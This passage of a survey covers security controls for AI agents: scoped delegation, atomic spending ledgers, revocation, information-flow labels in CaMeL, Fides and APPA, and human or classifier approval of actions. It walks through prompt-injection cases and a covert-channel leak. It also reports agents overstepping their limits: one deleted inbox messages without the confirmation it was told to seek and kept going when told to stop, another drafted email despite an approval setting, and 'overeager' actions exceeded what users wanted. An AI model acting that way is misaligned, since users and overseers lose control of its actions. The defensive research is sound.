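| Broker | No credential | Request operations that the broker will accept | Instruct the broker to stop |
| Short-lived token | A token for one task or session | Use or leak the token until it expires | Cancel the token or wait |
| Macaroon | A token with restrictions attached | Use or leak the token within its restrictions | Set an early expiry, or have the service reject the token by name |

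### Authority along a chain of agents

When an agent passes part of its work to another agent, the second one needs some authority too. The rule is that authority may stay the same or shrink at each step, but never grow. If C₀ is the set of effects that the user's grant allows, and C₁, C₂ and so on are the sets that successive agents receive, then

> C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

Each agent in the chain inherits all earlier conditions, such as an expiry time or a required approval, and may add more. CoSAI adds that the chain should stop if the next system can't express one of the restrictions. Otherwise, a sub-agent limited to the README could receive access to the whole repository because the next service can only set permissions for entire repositories.

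Common protocols don't yet enforce limits on delegated authority. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different organisations pass tasks to each other, and a signed card identifies each agent. But as Wei and Xiong point out, the card doesn't limit the authority that one agent gives another. They cite an extension called cA2A that adds such limits. Its developers report checking 5,400 generated delegation chains at about 0.22 milliseconds per step, so verification time shouldn't be an obstacle.

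Agents in a delegation chain can stay within every limit and still produce the wrong result. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind warn that small misunderstandings can spread down a long chain because each agent carries out any request that doesn't break a firm rule. They propose that agents question ambiguous requests or refer them to a person. Prompt injection could defeat this safeguard because it depends on the model's behaviour, but limits in a credential would still hold.

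### One purchase and two sub-agents

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy one laptop charger for at most $50. To save time, the agent sends a sub-agent to each of two shops and gives each sub-agent permission to buy one charger. Both permissions follow the rule that a sub-agent can't have more authority than the agent that delegates to it. But both sub-agents find a suitable charger and buy it, so the user receives two.

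Limits on individual agents therefore don't add up to a limit on the task. A shared counter seems the obvious remedy, but it fails if both sub-agents check it before either has updated it. Wei and Xiong use an atomic reservation, in which a shared ledger checks the limit and reserves the purchase in one indivisible step:

| Event | Counter that agents check and then update | Atomic reservation |
|---|---|---|
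| The first sub-agent asks to buy | The counter shows 0, so it may buy | The ledger reserves the only purchase for it |
| The second asks a moment later | The counter still shows 0, so it may buy | The ledger has nothing left and refuses |
| Result | Two chargers | One charger |

If *B* is the task's limit, the ledger accepts a new reservation only if afterwards

> reserved + completed ≤ B

Here *B* is 1. When a purchase goes through, the ledger moves it from reserved to completed, so the total stays the same. If the purchase definitely fails, the ledger can release the reservation and let the other sub-agent try.

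If the shop accepts an order but its confirmation never arrives, the sub-agent may order again. Each purchase therefore has a unique key that stays the same when the sub-agent retries, and a shop that supports such keys recognises the duplicate. If nobody knows whether an order went through, the ledger counts it as completed until somebody finds out. If the ledger is unavailable, the agent can't buy anything.

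The limit also applies to only one task, so an attacker who can start *n* tasks, each with a limit of *B*, can spend *nB* in total. Wei and Xiong would add a limit on each user's total across all tasks, but this would put more of the record-keeping in one central service. The agent's operator can already keep such records, but companies that don't trust each other have no common standard for sharing them.

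### What revocation can and cannot stop

Suppose the developer withdraws the documentation agent's authority halfway through a task. What this achieves depends on how far each action has got:

| Situation when she revokes access | What revocation can do |
|---|---|
| The agent has not yet read a file | Prevent the read |
| The agent has reserved a purchase but not placed the order | Cancel the reservation |
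| The shop has received the order | Request cancellation or a refund |
| The agent has already read a file | Prevent further reads, but not remove what the agent has learned |
| The agent has sent the file to someone else | Nothing |

Blocking an agent's access to a file doesn't control what happens to existing copies, which are easy to overlook. The agent may still have the file's text in its context or in a saved summary, and a sub-agent may have another copy. Controlling these copies requires rules that apply to the data wherever it is stored or sent.

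Revocation also takes time to work. A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry will keep accepting the token until it expires, even if the user has revoked it. If tokens last ten minutes, a hijacked agent may have nearly ten more minutes to act, enough to copy many files. A service can instead check the token with the issuer on every request, which stops the agent almost at once but adds delay and makes the service depend on the issuer being available.

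In Wei and Xiong's design, each grant has a version number. Revoking a grant raises its number, and the ledger then rejects new reservations under the old version. This doesn't stop a service that acknowledges the revocation and then acts anyway.

Revoking a permission in a chain of agents also means deciding who else loses access. If two teams use the same review agent and one withdraws its permission, cutting the agent off completely would disrupt the other team. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that records who authorised whom as a graph. Revocation removes one link, and the agent keeps its access as long as another independent path of authorisation remains.

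Wei and Xiong would grant an agent authority according to how reversible its actions are. The agent could have standing permission to read data or make reversible changes, but would need fresh human approval for payments, disclosures or physical actions that have no practical remedy. Tomašev and colleagues also want stricter limits on irreversible tasks. By this standard, sending a document outside the company needs more protection than deleting one that has a backup.

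### Wei and Xiong's formal model

The model that Wei and Xiong published in November 2026 combines these controls. It represents authority as a set of effects that the user allows for one task, such as "spend up to $50 at this shop", instead of a list of tools. Five "control planes" each answer one question about the task:

| Plane | Question | Answer for the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | What has the user authorised? | One charger for at most $50, this week |
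| Plan | What would the proposed plan do? | Compare two shops and buy from one |
| Delegation | Who else acts, and with what authority? | Two sub-agents, each limited to one shop |
| Flow | Where may data go? | The delivery address may go only to the chosen shop |
| State | Is the authority still valid and unused? | Nobody has reserved the purchase or revoked the grant |

The agent may proceed only if all of these checks succeed. Let C be the set of effects the grant allows, Ê(π) the estimated effects of the whole plan π, and κ(c) the effect contract of a single call c, listing everything the call might do. The central conditions are

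> Ê(π) ⊆ C, and κ(c) ⊆ C for every call c in π

Any required approvals must also be in place, the data flow must be permitted and the ledger must accept the reservation. The first condition is much the same as Zhou and Zhang's rule for choosing a plan, and the second applies it to every call. The software checks each call again just before running it, because the plan or the tool may have changed.

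Wei and Xiong prove five results about the model, each under stated assumptions:

| Result | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Delegation can't increase authority | Every step narrows the grant, and a monitor verifies the credential and checks each call |
| Text the agent reads can't widen its authority | Grants and contracts arrive signed, separately from that text, and a monitor checks every call |
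| Every effect that occurs is one the grant allows | Contracts list every possible effect, and no effect bypasses the monitor |
| Agents can't exceed a shared limit | Reservations are atomic, the ledger refuses requests when it can't check them, and retries don't count as new purchases |
| No restriction disappears between systems | Each system passes on data labels and restrictions with their meaning intact |

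The proofs are short, and most of the difficulty is in meeting the assumptions in the right-hand column. The third result follows almost at once if every contract is complete, but contracts for outside services may never be complete. An attacker who stole the key for signing a service's contracts could also forge one. The fifth result's assumption doesn't hold for MCP or A2A today, since neither protocol has built-in fields for the labels.

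The second result is also limited. If the grant allows any charger under $50, the result guarantees that a fake review can't get the agent to spend $500 or send the user's files to the reviewer, but the review can still persuade the agent to buy a bad charger.

Wei and Xiong compared 55 existing systems with the model and found none that covered all five planes. That is partly because they defined the planes themselves, but the comparison also shows a real gap, since very few systems track shared limits and revocation across services. They also propose measurements, such as how much of its authority an agent uses and how long it can keep acting after revocation. They have not yet measured the model in use or estimated the overhead of the ledger, contracts and credential handling.

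### NIST's work on agent identity

All of these designs must reliably establish which agent is making a request and for whom. An ordinary account doesn't suit an agent that may exist for only a few minutes, work for several people or have its model replaced. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes giving each agent a unique, short-lived identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. Services would verify that identity at every critical operation, so an altered agent would lose access.

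The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering similar questions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a February 2026 concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, asks whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, whether to tie it to particular hardware or software, and how to issue, update and revoke the agent's keys. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

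NIST has since said that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system operating them. It thinks existing methods of delegating access can serve many uses of agents. In September 2026, it also finalised general guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. These advise government agencies and cloud providers on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

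NIST has not yet chosen a standard design for agents. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (SI stands for super intelligence) invites further comments on what a project should cover and whether a working demonstration would be the best way to address the problem.

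## Rules that follow the data an agent has read

A credential controls which files an agent may open, but not where their contents go afterwards. The documentation agent may be allowed to read the repository's settings file and fetch manual pages, but it shouldn't be able to put a password from the file into a page's address. Information-flow control prevents this by attaching restrictions to the data. Anything the agent derives from the settings file, such as a summary or a web address, inherits the file's restrictions, and software checks them before the agent can send the data out.

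The FORGE monitor finds such connections by searching a record of past events. Information-flow control instead labels each piece of data with a summary of where it came from, so the check only needs the label.

### Labels and Denning's lattice

A label usually has a secrecy part, which lists who may read the data, and a trust part, which records whether an outsider could have written or altered it. In 1976, Dorothy Denning arranged labels in a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a single least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Data may flow to a destination only if the destination's label is at least as strict as the data's. According to Wei and Xiong, the idea that data carries its restrictions with it dates from this period.

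If R is the set of permitted readers and t the level of trust, then anything made from two pieces of data has the label

> (R₁, t₁) ⊔ (R₂, t₂) = (R₁ ∩ R₂, the lower of t₁ and t₂)

If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dave may read another, then only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) defines two rules for agents based on these labels. The sending rule lets an agent send data only to recipients who are permitted to read it. The action rule allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if nothing untrusted influenced it. The sending rule alone doesn't stop prompt injection, but it limits who can receive the data if an injection succeeds.

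For the documentation agent, suppose everything in the repository is public except the settings file:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of everything read so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | Anyone, trusted | Anyone, trusted | Allow |
| Read the source code | Anyone, trusted | Anyone, trusted | Allow |
| Read the settings file | Developer only, trusted | Developer only, trusted | Allow |
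| Fetch a manual page | None, because the fetch never happens | Developer only, trusted | Deny, because the website's owner would receive the request |

If the agent fetches the page before it opens the settings file, the sending rule allows the fetch. But the page is untrusted, so the action rule then stops the agent from writing the README. The agent can't finish the task in either order because the software treats everything in the prompt as one piece of data. CaMeL and Fides avoid this by keeping restricted data away from the model that chooses the actions.

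### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, develops Simon Willison's idea of dividing an agent between two models. It would handle the documentation task as follows:

1. A planning model receives only the developer's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole task as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores each result in a variable that the planning model never reads.
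3. When the task requires understanding some text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a policy receives the call, its arguments and their tags, and returns a verdict to allow or deny.

The plan might look like this:

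```python
code   = read_files("/repo/src")
manual = fetch_page("docs.example.org/parser")
text   = ask_quarantined_model("Write a README", code, manual)
write_file("/repo/README.md", text)
```

An instruction hidden in the manual could spoil the wording of the README, but it couldn't add a fifth line to the plan that sends out the developer's keys. If the plan contained branches, the instruction could at most affect which one the interpreter took. The tags guard against a different attack, in which the instruction changes an argument of a planned call, such as the recipient of an email.

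The planning model, like Conseca's rule writer, has trouble when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in a text that the model can't read. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL without its policy checks on a task that said to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, and an attacker's instruction got through.

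### How Fides carries labels through the agent loop

Fides, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses one action at a time. The user's request normally starts with the labels public and trusted. After each tool call, Fides labels the result by combining the labels of the call, its arguments and the data the tool read. If the result's label is more restrictive than the conversation's, Fides stores the result in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, so the conversation's label stays the same.

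The model can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, it can also read the variable's contents. The conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the policy may refuse later actions.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. The agent needs to find out whether one does, but it doesn't have to read the emails itself. Fides can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and a policy can accept that answer even though it comes from untrusted text, because one bit can't carry an injected instruction. Zhou and Zhang point out that one bit can still do great harm if the question is whether somebody has approved a confidential draft for release. The policy must therefore also depend on whether the source has the authority to answer.

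### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The attack figures leave out cases that the benchmark had misjudged, and the other columns show the share of tasks completed without an attack:

| Agent | Successful attacks | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
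| Ordinary agent, labels and checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides, labels and checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding data in variables let agents complete some tasks that label checks had blocked, except in travel, where most tasks could already run in an untrusted context. The researchers marked as untrusted every field that the benchmark's attacks used, which favoured the defences. The completion rates are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-4o is an old model.

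Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL in 2026 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori, which also plans before it reads. These are the results with GPT-5.2:

| Agent | Tasks completed without attack | Attacked runs in which the attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 239 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 231 of 231 |
| Randori, checks always on | 75.0% | 430 of 432 |

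Turning on CaMeL's policy checks nearly halved the number of tasks it completed. Nearly all the attacks failed even without the checks, because about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs needed a tool call that the plan would never contain. With so few tasks, the margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so Randori's lead over CaMeL without the checks could be due to chance. The table's attack figures also leave out the CaMeL runs that didn't finish.

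Costa and colleagues say that querying the quarantined model increases token use and delay, but they give no figures. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) later tested an agent built on Fides and counted the turns it took to complete tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab. The average rose from 5.45 to 6.14 with GPT-4o and fell from 6.26 to 5.60 with o3-mini. This suggests a modest overhead, although the number of tokens per turn can vary greatly.

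### When labels block the rest of the task

Combining labels can only make them stricter. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that after an agent has read *n* items with labels a₁ to aₙ, its label is

> L = L₀ ⊔ a₁ ⊔ … ⊔ aₙ

where L₀ is the label it started with. Reading more trusted or public data therefore never restores a permission. If an agent reads one stranger's web page directly, the action rule blocks every consequential action for the rest of the task.

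One remedy is authorised release, or declassification, which lets someone receive data that its label would otherwise block. The developer might allow the agent to send a colleague an error message that quotes the settings file. In APPA, such a decision covers one exact call and leaves the label unchanged, so the next message needs a new decision. A program that removes passwords can also produce a copy with a looser label, but that program becomes part of the trusted computing base.

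Authorised trust, or endorsement, lets untrusted data influence consequential actions. Kolluri and colleagues describe a harmless email containing a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. If the user endorses the email, she makes one decision instead of ten. But if an endorsed email turns out to be malicious, the action rule no longer protects her from any instruction in it.

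Randori's planning model can write endorsements into its plan before it reads any outside data. With Qwen3.7-plus, endorsements raised the share of completed tasks from 62.5 to 75 per cent, but they also allowed the only two attacks that succeeded against Randori. Both were runs of a task in which the user told the agent to make a payment according to a file whose contents the attacker had replaced. Without endorsements, the attack failed, but the agent couldn't do the legitimate version of the task either.

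Kolluri and colleagues' agent, Prudentia, extends Fides so that the model takes the restrictions into account when it plans. The model receives the labels and the rules for each tool, and before opening a variable it has to explain why it needs the contents and list the calls it will make next. It can then ask the user to endorse the data, or accept the stricter label if none of those calls requires trust. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation, so Prudentia asks the user about each call instead of offering a general option for declassification.

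On AgentDojo with o3-mini, the agents completed these shares of the tasks without any human approval:

| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that asks before every consequential action | 24.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 35.5% |
| Fides | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than Fides but needed 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed, compared with 36.8 for Fides. Both counts assume that people approve every legitimate action and stop every malicious one. On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 14.6 to 61.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the website. No attack diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. But the WASP tasks were easy for this kind of defence, because the agent only had to comment on or upvote a post, which it could do without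 reading untrusted text.

Labels can also make the remaining approval requests more useful. In tests of *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell that tracks information flow, an agent under attack made an average of 1.2 approval requests before a refusal stopped the attack, compared with 3.5 with a standard sandbox.

### Isolated branches in APPA

APPA lets an agent read restricted data in a temporary branch. The branch starts with a copy of the conversation and its label, and anything the branch reads changes only the branch's label. Before the branch starts, the main agent specifies the form of the answer, which can contain items such as yes-or-no values, numbers within a range or choices from a fixed list, but no free text. The software checks that the answer has this form and discards the branch's conversation.

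Kravchenko and colleagues describe a support agent that has to read a public issue tracker and then update internal records. A branch reads the page and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component name. If the operator's policy trusts answers in that form, the main agent can still update the records. A malicious page could make the branch report the wrong severity, so the operator must decide whether to accept that risk. Discarding a branch also doesn't undo its outside actions, such as sending an email.

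This would only partly help the documentation agent. A branch could read the manual and return the minimum supported version of Python, but it couldn't return an explanation for the README.

APPA checks both the agent's current label and the label that a call would produce. This matters for a tool that reads a confidential file and emails it in a single call, because the agent's label is still public when the call begins. If APPA refuses a call, it lists the permitted ways to continue, such as getting an authorised release or using a branch.

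The researchers tested APPA with three 2026 models: GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They compared it with two configurations of Fides that they had set up themselves. The ranges cover all the models and both configurations, with and without a prompt that encouraged the agent to follow embedded instructions:

| Benchmark | APPA: tasks completed | APPA: attacks that succeeded | Fides: tasks completed | Fides: attacks that succeeded |
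|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench | 64.2–76.7% | 0% | 24.2–74.2% | 0–30.8% |
| Bench-Corp | 87–91% | 0% | 36–46% | 26–35% |

The Bench-Corp comparison is weak evidence that APPA is better than Fides. Kravchenko and colleagues designed the benchmark to exercise APPA's features, and their Fides policies had no rules for some of what the benchmark tests, such as the order of actions. Removing parts of APPA was more informative. The agent running GPT-5.6 Luna completed only 35.0 per cent of the Bench-Corp tasks without APPA's suggested ways to continue, and 56.5 per cent without branches. No attacks succeeded in either case, so these features mainly help the agent complete its tasks.

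They left out AgentDojo because its attacks no longer work on new models. GPT-5.6 Luna followed none of the injected instructions in 160 unprotected runs of the office tasks, while GPT-4o had followed 31 per cent. If every AgentDojo attack fails against a recent model with a defence, the model may have resisted the attacks without the defence's help. An attacker who adapts to the model might still succeed, so such defences may still be needed.

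### Wrong labels and missing labels

Every guarantee so far depends on accurate labels. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it. If somebody has shared the email more widely, the label is merely stricter than necessary. But if a connector marked public comments on a repository as trusted, an instruction in one of them could trigger any action that the rules allow in a trusted context.

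Labels also disappear when data passes through a service that doesn't store them. If an agent saves a confidential summary in an ordinary notes service, the text no longer has its restrictions when it is retrieved in the next task. APPA marks the origin of such data as unknown and refuses any sensitive action that depends on the missing label until trusted software supplies one.

Data can lose its label between two agents even when each tracks labels correctly. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a group of three CaMeL agents to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside address. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated this instruction as data, but the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent. The notification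 agent's planning model treated the whole request as the user's instructions and added an email to the outside address.

Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In its developers' benchmark, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. The separate channels made little difference to the average attack success rate, but they close a gap that an attacker could target. They also reduced the number of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

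### Leaks through the agent's choices

An agent can reveal a secret without copying any of it. The documentation agent, for example, could leak a key through its choice of manual pages. The guarantee that Costa and colleagues prove for Fides covers data the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's sequence of calls. They considered a stronger guarantee too restrictive because it would rule out almost every publicly visible action once the agent had read a secret.

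CaMeL tracks some of these choices, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses others. Their example adapts a problem that J. S. Fenton described in 1974. In simplified form:

```python
flag = True
rich = True
if balance > 1000000:
    flag = False
if flag:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich")
```

If the balance is above a million, the program changes `flag`, and CaMeL marks `flag` as secret. The program then skips the line that would have changed `rich`, so `rich` keeps its public label and the email goes out. If the balance is lower, the program sets `rich` to false and sends nothing. The outsider learns whether the customer is rich, even though the last check used only a public value.

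### What the LLMbda proofs cover

LLMbda is a small programming language for agents, and it has an exact mathematical definition. Its programs can query a model, copy or clear a conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value has a label, and anything a program decides based on a secret is labelled secret too. The language stops a program that tries to change a public conversation based on a secret, which rules out leaks like the one in CaMeL.

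Garby and colleagues proved in the proof-checking language Lean that this works for every program in LLMbda. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in data that an observer may not see. Let μ and ν be the probabilities of the results she can see in each run, and let d be the probability that a run produces no result, for instance because a check stopped it. Then the statistical distance Δ between μ and ν, which is half the sum of the differences in probability, satisfies

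> Δ(μ, ν) ≤ (d(μ) + d(ν)) / 2

If both runs always finish, the right-hand side is zero and the observer learns nothing about the secret. If each fails to finish 2 per cent of the time, the distance is at most 0.02. These small leaks can add up if an attacker can make the agent repeat the task many times.

Another theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data can't release secrets, whatever the attacker writes in that data. The team also proved that the interpreter that runs the agent and calls the model matches the definition, so the guarantees apply to the working program. That proof assumes that the model's answers follow fixed probabilities given the conversation.

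The proofs treat tools and data sources as parts of the LLMbda program, so they don't cover what a real bank or website does with a request. They also assume that the developer labels the sources correctly and puts checks on the sensitive tools. They don't guarantee that endorsed data is trustworthy. The two successful attacks on Randori didn't violate any of the theorems, because the plan had endorsed the file that contained the false payment request.

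## Approval of exceptions by people and by models

Under a strict default-deny policy, an action that no rule covers fails. Many systems instead hold the action and ask for approval, because nobody can write rules for everything a task will need. Asking restrains the agent only if software blocks the action until the answer arrives. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites the case of a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Her instruction to confirm was only text in the prompt, and nothing enforced it.

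Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that either permits a sensitive operation or expands the grant. These are different decisions. When the documentation agent asks to write the README, the developer's grant already covers that file, so she only has to decide whether the text is good enough. When it asks to fetch a page from a second website because the manual links to it, approving the request expands the grant. If her approval lasts for the rest of the session, an injected instruction can use the new site too. If both requests appear as the same "Allow?" button, she may expand the grant without realizing it.

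### What a request should show and how long the answer holds

The developer can judge the request for the second website only if she knows the page's exact address, why the agent is requesting it, what data the agent would send there and whether she can undo the result. The prompts in Yan's study described the data, recipient or amount in plain language, hid the tool's technical name behind a "more info" icon and didn't recommend an answer. Researchers still know little about how developers interpret individual requests, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners.

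Sharma and Grossman let the user choose how an agent responds when AC4A denies it access. In one mode, the agent asks for the missing permission and shows exactly what AC4A denied. In another, instead of requesting permission, it suggests a way around the resource or asks how to proceed. In a third, a model infers the permissions and presents them to the user for confirmation. Sharma and Grossman consider the first two modes the most secure, provided users set the permissions themselves.

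An answer to an approval request can apply to one action, to a session or indefinitely. Even an answer for one action can become outdated. Zhou and Zhang point out that a contact's details may change while an approved message waits in a queue. The system therefore has to check again just before it sends the message. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a Codex user can override the automatic reviewer's refusal of an action, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse again.

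Many users prefer to give standing approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands by June 2026. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write any Python program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar rules among OpenAI staff, including one that always let Codex start another copy of itself with the safeguards off.

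### What approval rates show about attention

Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude Code's users approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts, and in August it gave the figure as 97 per cent. The company takes this as a sign of fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them, but the approval rate alone is not enough to show this. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a user who checks each one carefully will approve 97 per cent of them, and a user who never reads them will approve only slightly more. Users also reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, which at least suggests that they read plans. But people also reject plans for many reasons other than danger, such as preferring another design.

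*Beyond permission prompts* also reports that running commands in an operating-system sandbox cut the number of permission prompts by 84 per cent in Anthropic's internal use. Other organisations may see a different reduction, and the figure doesn't measure whether people examined the remaining prompts more carefully.

Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users but interrupted the agent more. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let everything through in about 20 per cent of sessions, and that interruptions rose only slightly with experience. Anthropic suggests that experienced users stop checking each action and intervene when something goes wrong. They may also just give the agent longer tasks, which provide more occasions to interrupt it. Logs of clicks don't show what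 the user read, and an interruption can come too late to save a deleted file.

Measuring how carefully people review approval requests requires planting a dangerous one. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This difference is much better evidence of fatigue than a high approval rate. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they weren't working on their own code, so developers protecting their own code might refuse more often.

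### Standing rules and predicted answers

One way to reduce prompts is to have people decide in advance. Yan tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request, such as reading bank transactions to help budget for a trip. One group decided whether to approve each action, another saw only the actions a model referred to them, and the third began by setting rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

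| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules protected people least, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules and so postponed the decision. When prompted, they approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on each action individually. Setting rules may have made them feel safer than they were, although the study didn't test this. The study involved no real money or messages, and the gap between the rules and the model's review was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The model also referred all seven unrequested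 actions to the participants, so the study didn't test a reviewer that decides alone.

A system can also predict the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 participants which personal data an assistant should share in various scenarios. Their predictor combines a language model that reads the user's past choices with a method that draws on the choices of similar users. It was right 85.1 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose to 94.4 per cent when only its confident predictions were counted, but this left the other decisions open. With no history of the user's choices, accuracy was 66.9 per cent, and choices from one to four earlier requests improved it by 10.8 per cent.

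Even the confident predictions were wrong about once in 18 cases, which is a high error rate for data as sensitive as a passport number. A correct prediction only matches the user's own answer, and Wu and colleagues found that participants often shared too much or too little.

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for comparing such designs. The platform applies the user's stored rules first and passes any call they don't approve to a permission assistant, which can consult the user. The paper compares six assistants in three scenarios. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the user's effort, but no design was best in every scenario. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule, and Yan notes that such a rule may not fit a later case. The evaluation simulated three kinds of user, so it didn't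 measure how often real people make mistakes.

### What commercial agents let users control

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. The proposals mostly pursued three aims: little effort for the user, precisely defined policies, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. None fully achieved all three, and only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later. The commercial agents were better at allowing changes, but generally offered a choice between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that users could barely see or control.

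In the Claude chatbot, researchers set a tool to "Needs approval", but Claude still created an email draft without asking. The call was recorded as not requiring approval. The only other settings were to always allow the tool or block it, so users had no way to require approval. Cowork didn't carry folder permissions into new sessions, but reopened sessions kept them, and the researchers found no way to revoke them inside the app. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking and had no permission settings for that browser.

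Codex made its automatic reviewer more visible, with a switch that was off by default, but the switch applied to every tool in a session. Michael and Roesner could examine these products only from the outside, in May and June 2026, and the settings have changed since. In October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps for several types of subscription.

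### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block an action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first allow edits inside the project folder and actions that only read or search. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons about the flagged actions and can allow them.

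The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent therefore can't argue for a bad action, and an instruction hidden in a web page can't reach the classifier directly. A separate check scans tool output for injected instructions and warns the agent about them. However, the classifier lacks context for some decisions. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

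Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 52 real overeager actions, in which Claude had exceeded what the user wanted. The classifier caught about 83 per cent and missed 17 per cent, or about nine cases. With so few cases, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 70 to 91 per cent. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Its first stage alone missed only 6.6 per cent of the overeager actions but blocked 8.5 per cent of the ordinary calls.

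In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had authorised. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's shared history. The classifier treated permission for the task as permission for a drastic way of doing it, so the agent could do more than anyone had decided to allow.

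When an action is blocked, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, so a false alarm usually requires only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

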